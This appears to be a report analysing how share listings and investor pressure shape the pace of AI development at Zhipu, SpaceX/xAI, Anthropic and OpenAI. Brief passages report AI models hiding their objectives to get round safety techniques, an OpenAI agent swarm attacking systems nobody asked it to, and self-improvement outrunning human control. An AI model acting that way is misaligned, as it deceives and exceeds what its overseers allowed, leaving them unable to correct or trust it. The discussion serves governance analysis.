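Zhipu's shares reacted more to new models than to profits. In its first annual results as a listed company, Zhipu reported revenue of 724 million yuan, below the 760 million analysts had forecast, but its shares still rose by as much as 35%, according to Index.vn's *Zhipu AI, China's AI unicorn, posts 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan* (2026). Stein's model predicts something like this for a young company whose current earnings are a poor guide to its future. Zhipu's value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June after the release of GLM-5.2, then fell by nearly half by the end of August. Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that analysts expected 5 billion yuan of revenue for 2026. To reach that, Zhipu would need more than four times as much revenue in the second half as in the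 first, which gives it a strong reason to release models quickly.

Zhipu has not obviously sped up its releases so far, with new versions of its main model coming out about every two months both before and after it listed. It has kept releasing weights, and it describes openness as a way to win users. It says that outside security teams test its models first and that only verified researchers get access to the models' most sensitive hacking abilities. This restriction limits access but doesn't delay release, and the Future of Life Institute noted that the company had published no overall safety framework. In its interim report, Zhipu also tells shareholders that it aims for each model to help train the next, with less and less human work, though people would still judge the risks. Zhipu presents this kind of self-improvement to investors as a reason for growth, while many safety researchers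 see it as one of the most dangerous steps in AI development.

When MiniMax listed, it earned most of its money from consumer apps, including one in which people chat with AI characters. Its shares had about tripled by spring. After listing, it sold shares and bonds that brought in far more than the listing itself, which is the clearest financial benefit in either company's record. MiniMax also kept releasing model weights, including those of M2.5 in February. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it, so its safety practices are harder to compare.

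Hong Kong requires only half-yearly and annual results, so neither company has to report every quarter. Their shares still swing with each new model or price change, which suggests that the SEC's proposal would do little to calm investors in an American lab.

### SpaceX lists before reaching Mars

In June 2013 Elon Musk tweeted that SpaceX could list only in the very long term, once its Mars transporter flew regularly (The Next Web, *Elon Musk responds to SpaceX IPO rumor*, 2013). He explained why in an email to staff the next day (reprinted from Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk in GuruFocus' *I am a better investor because I am a businessman*). He wrote that shares in companies attempting big technical advances swing violently, which distracts employees. He argued that investors judge each quarter separately, so they punish a company when a launch slips by a few weeks into the next quarter,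 and that lawyers sue whenever the share price drops. He said his other companies, Tesla and SolarCity, had listed only because they needed so much capital.

Musk had run a listed company, and his fear about launch dates is the same one economists have about earnings targets. But he was also trying to persuade staff to stop asking for a listing, which gave him a reason to make it sound bad. He left himself room to reconsider, and when someone posted the email in 2021, he replied that "a lot has happened in 8 years", according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Replies to Tweet on SpaceX Staying Private* (2021).

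In December 2025 SpaceX's finance chief told staff that a listing could pay for far more flights of Starship, the rocket meant for Mars, as well as AI data centres in space, a Moon base and missions to Mars, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX official confirms it is considering an IPO*. When SpaceX filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in June, it expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit later that year. Musk therefore listed the company well before it met his own condition.

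SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings in the first three months of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and $7.7 billion of that went to AI. Research spending on Starship was about 25% higher than its quarterly average for 2025, but Starship's share of the much larger budget shrank. The budget shifted toward AI because SpaceX had bought xAI in February. Musk controlled both companies and made that decision four months before the public could buy SpaceX shares. As with Tesla, he listed SpaceX when it needed more capital than it could comfortably raise in private.

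The SpaceX prospectus also describes terms that address some of Musk's old complaints. The company's bylaws send certain shareholder claims to arbitration instead of court, and Musk's voting control means investors can't remove him after a failed launch. He will receive a billion of his shares outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The Mars condition ties his pay to the company's mission, but it is too distant to affect many decisions this decade. His other shares were worth about $640 billion at the offer price, which gives him a more immediate reason to care what investors think.

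A month before the listing, Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 AI chips in xAI's data centres. Either side could cancel at 90 days' notice after the first three months. The price comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX said it still had enough computing power for its own Grok models. The deal made a division that had lost $6.4 billion in 2025 look much better to new investors, but a private owner would have welcomed the money too. The evidence behind xAI's drop to a failing safety grade also predates the listing, as does the company's failure to answer the institute's questionnaire, which it had answered for the previous edition.

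SpaceX's share price has been volatile, as Musk expected. The shares closed 19% above the $135 offer price on their first day, 12 June. *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* (Combs, 2026) reported that by 23 June, when they briefly touched $147.11, they had lost their gains since trading began. On 15 July they fell to $134, below the offer price for the first time. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributed this to profit-taking, doubts about the valuation and a $25 billion bond sale for AI and other infrastructure. By then investors were waiting for the next Starship test flight, as Musk had feared. According to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), the New York Times reported that OpenAI had SpaceX's experience in mind when it leaned towards delaying its own listing.

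SpaceX increased its investment despite the swings in its share price. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion and a net profit of $4.4 billion, which implies capital spending of about $19.6 billion, nearly double the first-quarter amount. If Anthropic paid the full monthly fee, its rent made up about a quarter of the revenue. The founder's control and the cash from the listing both help explain why SpaceX could invest so much while its shares struggled, but its accounts don't show how much each contributed.

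### The share falls of autumn 2026

Technology shares then fell across the market. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Alphabet's shares had already dropped sharply after its third-quarter results, and SpaceX's slipped 2.2% between 10 and 12 November.

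It is too early to know how these companies responded. SpaceX's and Alphabet's latest accounts cover July to September, so they reflect decisions made before the worst falls. Their accounts for the last quarter will come out in early 2027, and Zhipu and MiniMax will probably publish theirs in March. Companies can act quickly, as Meta did in 2022 when it made cuts within weeks of its share price collapse. But those cuts spared Zuckerberg's favourite project, and AI is now the favourite project at most of these companies. The falls also exposed private developers, because OpenAI was raising money from investors who could see the same prices.

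If the falls continue, they could slow AI development more than any safety promise has, because developers would have less money for data centres. The slowdown wouldn't count as pacing, because nobody would have chosen it for safety or used it to test models more carefully. A developer short of cash could also release a finished model early to bring in revenue, and cut safety work that customers don't pay for.

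## Anthropic's listing: its prospectus, its voting rules and its promises

Anthropic began trading on 19 November, two weeks after the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. No other listed AI developer has promised so specifically to put safety ahead of profit, or adopted such elaborate voting rules to support that promise. The rules give outside shareholders no say in when the company trains or releases a model. They do less to restrain the founders and staff, whose wealth now depends on the share price.

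### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. On the cover page, it reminded investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh their interests against its public purpose. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, and shareholders of a listed company can sue over how directors strike this balance only if they together own at least $2 million of its shares. A board is therefore fairly safe in court whether it delays a model for safety reasons or releases one too early.

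About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Claude writes a large and growing part of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could spoil that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubted that any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe.

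These warnings are weaker evidence of the company's intentions than they look. Lawyers put every danger they can think of into a prospectus, because shareholders can't easily claim that a company hid a risk it had described. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who has followed the company for years, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and understated the company's willingness to pay for safety. Nolan compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, so both could be right.

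Anthropic also described a dispute in which it had already lost business over its principles. The US military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that it could lose customers over the dispute whatever the courts decide. Anthropic made this choice while it was private, but it was still fighting the case when it asked the public for money. That is decent evidence that it will give up revenue to limit what customers do with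 its models, though holding back its own best model would probably cost it much more.

The business plan is harder to reconcile with caution. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or having AI models build their own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Six weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had given the same process as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. He wrote that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models.

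Anthropic has plenty of cash. By Mowshowitz's count it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. The listing and the private placement added nearly $118 billion before fees. In Stein's model, a company with this much money should care less about its current share price, because it doesn't need to sell more shares soon.

But it has promised to spend far more money than it has. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, highlighted $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and by the listing the infrastructure total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Anthropic's cash of about $249 billion would cover a little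 over a quarter of that. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic will pay over many years and may be able to renegotiate, but it has to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments, as it would if it were still private. Chip makers and data-centre companies such as Google, Broadcom and Nvidia also bought shares in the private placement, so some shareholders have a second reason to want Anthropic to use more computing power.

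### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and most investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
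| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced parts of the structure to Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the board. Anthropic combined two devices that companies usually use separately. It gave its founders control over ordinary votes and gave control over most board seats to a mission guardian, a body with power to protect the company's purpose even against its investors.

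The voting weight of Anthropic's single Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares the company issues. This lets the founders outvote all other shareholders combined. Yet Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F votes, so four founders who agree control every general vote, including the election of three directors. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The ordinary shareholders would then decide the outcome.

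The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In late October the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. The others were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. They may know how to ask managers hard questions, but none made a career in AI research, so they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

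The trust can elect four of the seven directors, but it had filled only three of those seats before the listing, and the fourth was still vacant in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the three as Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the two groups had voted against each other, the result would have been a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive would have broken under the charter in force before the listing.

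The trust doesn't fully control its fourth seat either. It has to treat one of its four directors as "designated". If it appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but it exempts companies controlled by one holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust and the founders are therefore sure of three seats each, and in a serious dispute employees could choose the seventh director.

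The founders can also end the trust altogether. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block it. If the founders' 50.1% counts in the shareholder vote, the seven could abolish the trust by themselves. If it doesn't, they would need the support of large funds and other investors, since founders and staff together own only about a fifth of the company.

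Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slow. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust's position may therefore strengthen with time, but the decisions that most worry Amodei could come within the next year or two.

### A dispute over delaying a model

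Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model and its testers find that it could help someone make a biological weapon. They want two more months to fix this. OpenAI is about to release a model of similar ability, and analysts expect a good quarter from Anthropic.

| Wants the delay | Wants the release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and trust's directors | Outside shareholders | Delay |
| Trust's directors | Founders | Depends on the staff and on whether the founders stay united |
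| Testers or outside shareholders | Founders and trust's directors | Release |

Outside shareholders have almost no way to stop a delay that the founders want. They can't outvote the Class F share, they have no vote on the trust's four seats, and they can't end the trust without the founders. An activist fund that bought 5% of the company could write a critical letter, as TCI did to Alphabet and Altimeter did to Meta, but it couldn't win a board seat. Shareholders could also sell their shares or sue over misleading statements. Anthropic is better protected from shareholder pressure than Uber, Etsy or GM ever were.

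The dispute is much closer if the founders want to release the model and the trust's directors don't. Managers normally decide when to release a product, so the trust's directors would first have to hear about the danger, which is easier because Liddell and Narasimhan sit on the board's safety and risk committee. The trust's directors would then have to bring the matter to the full board and win a vote. If all four of the trust's seats were filled and the four voted together, they could win by four to three.

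The founders could persuade one trust director, which is probably how most such disputes would end. If the vacancy was the designated seat and the trust tried to fill it with someone who favoured the delay, the nominating committee could send the choice to the staff. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees in such a dispute. The founders could also threaten to end the trust, and the threat might work without being carried out.

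*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions as well as choose directors. But the company would still have to keep working after the trust intervened. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff and investors revolted, and he was back within four days (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Anthropic's trust could also be forced to back down, even after winning every vote, if enough researchers threatened to leave with the founders.

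In the last case nobody inside the company can force a delay. A shareholder proposal would fail against the founders' votes, and a tester who disagreed could only complain or resign. The outside evaluators Anthropic let in this autumn can report what they see, but they can't halt a release. The voting rules make it easier for the founders to be cautious, but they would protect the founders and the trust's directors just as well if both stopped being cautious.

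### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of mission guardians

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that mission guardians like the trust can harm both investors and the mission they are meant to protect. In their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they found only three companies that had ever given such guardians power to override investors in a for-profit business: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*).

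When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years any disagreements stayed private. In July 2021 the independent board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the occupied territories.

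Unilever then faced counter-boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of its shares. The share price fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. Activist investors bought stakes, and the chief executive later left. In 2022 Unilever overrode the independent directors, who had tried to end the sales there, and gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. Unilever later separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the company, so the independent directors could no longer cost it money.

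Fried and Reiter draw two lessons from this. Investors can lose a great deal of money when guardians act for a cause that most shareholders don't share. And owners who lose enough will find a way round the guardians, which can leave the cause worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. They read OpenAI's 2023 crisis the same way, because Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left.

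The Unilever figures make the first lesson look stronger than it is. In the same week as the announcement about Israel, Unilever warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins. Its shares dropped again in January 2022, near the end of the six months, when its bid for GSK's consumer-health business became public. The ice-cream dispute caused some of the loss, but nobody can say how much. The second lesson doesn't depend on the share price and is more convincing, although it rests on only two failures, and the guardians acted abruptly in both.

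Unilever's shareholders gained nothing from the boycott, but Anthropic's would suffer badly if one of its models caused a disaster, so up to a point they share the trustees' aim of keeping its models safe. The two groups differ over small chances of very large harm, because shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while a catastrophe could kill people who own none. Even well-informed investors would therefore accept more risk than the trustees should.

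In June 2026 Fried thought Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because a large majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors, a power he called a kill switch. He expected this to keep the trustees moderate, since they would back off if investors strongly disliked a plan. By October, according to the prospectus and NPR's account of it, the founders could veto ending the trust, so investors could no longer do it alone.

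This weakens Fried's reason for trusting the structure, at least from an investor's point of view. Investors who dislike a delay now have to persuade all seven founders to do anything about the trust. The founders are in the position Unilever once held, able to remove the guardians if they lose patience with them. Trustees who know what happened at Ben & Jerry's may decide never to provoke the founders. They would then influence decisions quietly or not at all, and outsiders could hardly tell which.

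Fried also named a drawback that arises even without a dispute. In a fast-moving business, he said, needing the agreement of one more body "can throw sand in the gears". Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati chose not to have guardians at the AI companies they started after leaving OpenAI. For people who think AI is moving too fast, though, the purpose of the trust is to slow things down somewhat.

### Staff who can vote and sell

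Anthropic's employees matter more to its safety decisions than Uber's did, because they can vote on the designated director and could wreck the company by leaving. According to NPR, its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, whose stakes are each worth more than $20 billion, the average for the other employees is about $17 million. Early employees hold much more than recent ones.

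Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprinted a Reuters report. A 1% fall in the share price costs him at least $200 million, more than ten times as much. In terms of the earlier worked example, the Class F share lowers the weight that founders have to put on today's price, because nobody can dismiss them over a bad quarter, but their own holdings raise it again. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them less interested in personal gain, but a founder with ambitious plans for charity might also want the shares to do well.

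Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes decisions for safety that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, thinks that sudden wealth will "raise the temperature and egos" inside Anthropic. Both claims are plausible, but neither has been tested there. Staff have held valuable shares for years and could sometimes sell them in private rounds, so the listing changed their wealth on paper less than it changed how easily they can sell.

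Money can also make people more independent. A researcher who sold $4 million of shares on the first day can afford to resign over a release or vote against the founders. Babina and colleagues found that listed firms lost more staff to start-ups. If Anthropic's most cautious people leave in the same way, those who stay will be the voters who matter in a dispute over the designated director.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, before the listing, and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani's Associated Press report *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). His message started a wider argument in the industry about the speed of AI development.

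### What Anthropic loosened before it listed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards at each step up in a model's abilities. The company promised to pause training if it couldn't have them ready in time. This was the closest thing any lab had to a binding promise about the pace of development, though only Anthropic could enforce it.

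Anthropic weakened the policy at least twice while it was private. In May 2025, days before releasing the first model that needed its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security rules for that level so that they no longer covered theft by some of its own employees. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. In return, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals.

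Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while its rivals continued. He has a point, because a careful lab that stops leaves AI development to less careful ones. But a promise that applies only to a company with a big lead is easy to escape, because the company itself judges how big its lead is.

The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five parties that might delay a lab's next training run: the lab itself through its scaling policy, its customers, its computing partners, its public shareholders and its trust. It rules out all but the trust. According to the essay, Anthropic released itself from its scaling policy's constraints while it was still private. That timing is the main reason to doubt that public shareholders caused the retreat. Anthropic's rivals, listed and private, weakened similar promises over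 the same period.

The prospect of a listing could still have had some influence. Anthropic had reportedly hired a law firm to prepare for one by December 2025, two months before it rewrote the policy. Uber began preparing for public shareholders about 18 months before it listed. A company that expects to write a prospectus has a good reason to remove an absolute promise that it might have to break, because breaking it could bring lawsuits. No public evidence shows that this was Anthropic's reason, and competition alone explains the change well enough.

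### Amodei's promises and his critics

In September 2026 Amodei instead called on the whole industry to slow down. Besides self-improvement, he cited an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minor, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two would help a great deal, because today's models are good enough for researchers to study what can go wrong.

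He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to only the first step. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Outside evaluation makes promises easier to check, but it does not slow development. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own.

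At the Nasdaq on 19 November, Amodei went further, promising that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to train and release its models, so that it could be confident they were safe and people could still control them. He said commercial and political pressure would not change that. On CNBC that day, he compared recent progress to a car that could suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the time it gained to build its models properly.

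The pledge has no legal force of its own, and "as long as is necessary" leaves Amodei to judge how long that is. Critics could quote the pledge if he broke it, and shareholders might sue if the company had meant something else when he made it, but neither would stop a release. The car comparison also suggests the plan's limits, since 90 is still 50% faster than the old speed.

Huamani saw a contradiction in a company that warns of catastrophe from a technology its shareholders now want to profit from. Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the company's central tensions. He answers with what he calls a race to the top, arguing that if a careful company also succeeds commercially, rivals will copy its practices to attract staff and customers. On this view a successful listing helps the mission, and he told the Nasdaq audience that a stronger financial position would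 strengthen the company's resolve.

Mowshowitz accepts that rivals copy some of Anthropic's good practices, but he objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that they also copy its race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that because Anthropic's own standards are still too low, raising its rivals to the same level isn't worth the extra speed. He adds that a lab can influence its rivals from second place. Amodei concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he thinks the effect is weaker. They disagree mostly about how dangerous the next few models will be, which a share listing can't settle.

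In the second essay, Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The Pentagon dispute and the company's decision to hold back the first version of Claude in 2022 support his claim. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. The February revision is a case where it didn't. Anthropic made all of these decisions before its listing.

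### The first two weeks

On 30 November, 11 days after the first trade, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

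After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. The Reuters report in the Straits Times took the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait is. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Even that overstates the burden on Anthropic, because the rule lets it sell the new model, or use it for safety research, from the first day.

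The six-week delay is the more serious step. Amodei calls it "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% between the second and third quarters. If all that growth had come from better models, running six weeks behind would have cut revenue by about 16%, or about $2.7 billion in a quarter like the third. The real cost is probably lower but not trivial, because new customers and extra computing power also drive growth. If the labs are that close together, the delay also goes beyond the February policy, under which Anthropic would hold back alone only if it had a significant lead.

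This postponement fits the definition of pacing better than anything Uber, Google or Meta did, and it came from a company with public shareholders. But it is only one decision, and its timing makes it hard to interpret. Anthropic probably postponed the November training run before the listing or around the same time, so the people who decided may not yet have had a share price to watch. Outsiders can't check whether the run would otherwise have started on time. Anthropic also had political reasons to look careful, because calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington.

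Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. On the morning of 30 November they were up about 8% at $98.85, having dipped below the $83 offer price the week before. A single morning is weak evidence of what investors thought, especially when the price had swung so widely since the first day of trading. They may have liked the essay, ignored it, or decided that six weeks would cost less than a security failure.

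By 4 December the shares had traded for only 11 days. Anthropic hasn't yet reported a quarter as a listed company, missed a forecast or faced an activist investor, and most of its staff's shares remain unsold. The first visible test may come in January, when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. By then it will know its results for the last quarter of 2026, and investors will be waiting for them.

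## OpenAI and the pressure of private money

This winter OpenAI will face many of the same choices as Anthropic, but without a share price to watch. Altman says being private helps the company put safety first. But since at least 2024, OpenAI's private investors have attached conditions to their money, which they used to push for a change in its legal form.

### Money with a deadline

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary in 2019 that the nonprofit owned and oversaw. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, 100 times for the earliest, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, but its founders thought that was possible.

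In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors bought notes that would convert into a little more than 4% of the shares once OpenAI met their conditions. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that they could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't finish changing to a for-profit structure within two years. According to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, they could instead try to negotiate a larger stake. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year, so a refund would have hurt it badly.

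OpenAI had some power over its investors too. It asked them not to fund five rivals, according to Silicon UK's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Raises $6.6bn In Funding*. Thrive Capital, which led the round, could invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*.

Part of OpenAI's next funding round depended on its restructuring. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with the first $10 billion due in April. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set the second payment at up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalised its "economic waterfall" by the end of the year, with some leeway into early 2026, and $10 billion if it didn't. The waterfall is the rules for who receives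 OpenAI's profits and in what order. Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, half the investment.

OpenAI's investors put in writing the change they wanted, a date and a sum. This is better evidence of investor influence than anything in Uber's history, where reporters heard that investors had urged a sale. But OpenAI's managers also wanted the change. They promised it in 2024 to attract investors, who then protected themselves in case OpenAI didn't deliver.

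Suppose, for illustration, that the caps for all investors and staff added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules. With 26% of the shares, roughly its stake after the restructuring, it would receive $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules but would receive $260 billion under the new ones. It does better under the new rules if the total is below about $1.35 trillion. In exchange, it gave up part of its claim on the very large payouts that the caps were meant for, although it also received a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

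### What the foundation kept

OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, in this case all of humanity. She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. It completed the change on 28 October 2025, after Bonta secured concessions of his own and agreed not to oppose the plan in court, as he told Fortune (2025).

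The compromise was possible because SoftBank's condition concerned profits, not control. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The attorneys general did more to preserve the mission guardian than OpenAI's private status did, and could do so only because OpenAI, unlike most AI companies, had started as a charity.

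The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has strong powers on paper. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets them out:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Anthropic's trust elects only four directors of seven.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors.
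- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors would also weigh shareholders' interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk thresholds.

Zico Kolter, who chairs that committee, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. These terms bind OpenAI more tightly than promises alone would, because the California Attorney General can take a dispute over the agreement to court.

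Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, nevertheless called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, by dismissing Altman in 2023, but had to take him back within days. Most of the foundation's directors can also sit on the company's board, because the agreement requires only Kolter and one other director to be off it within a year. Those who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, provided by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

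Critics of the original plan were more positive about parts of the settlement. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, had worried that the nonprofit would run charitable projects in health and education while the business pursued its own goals. It was pleased that the company's charter now contains the mission.

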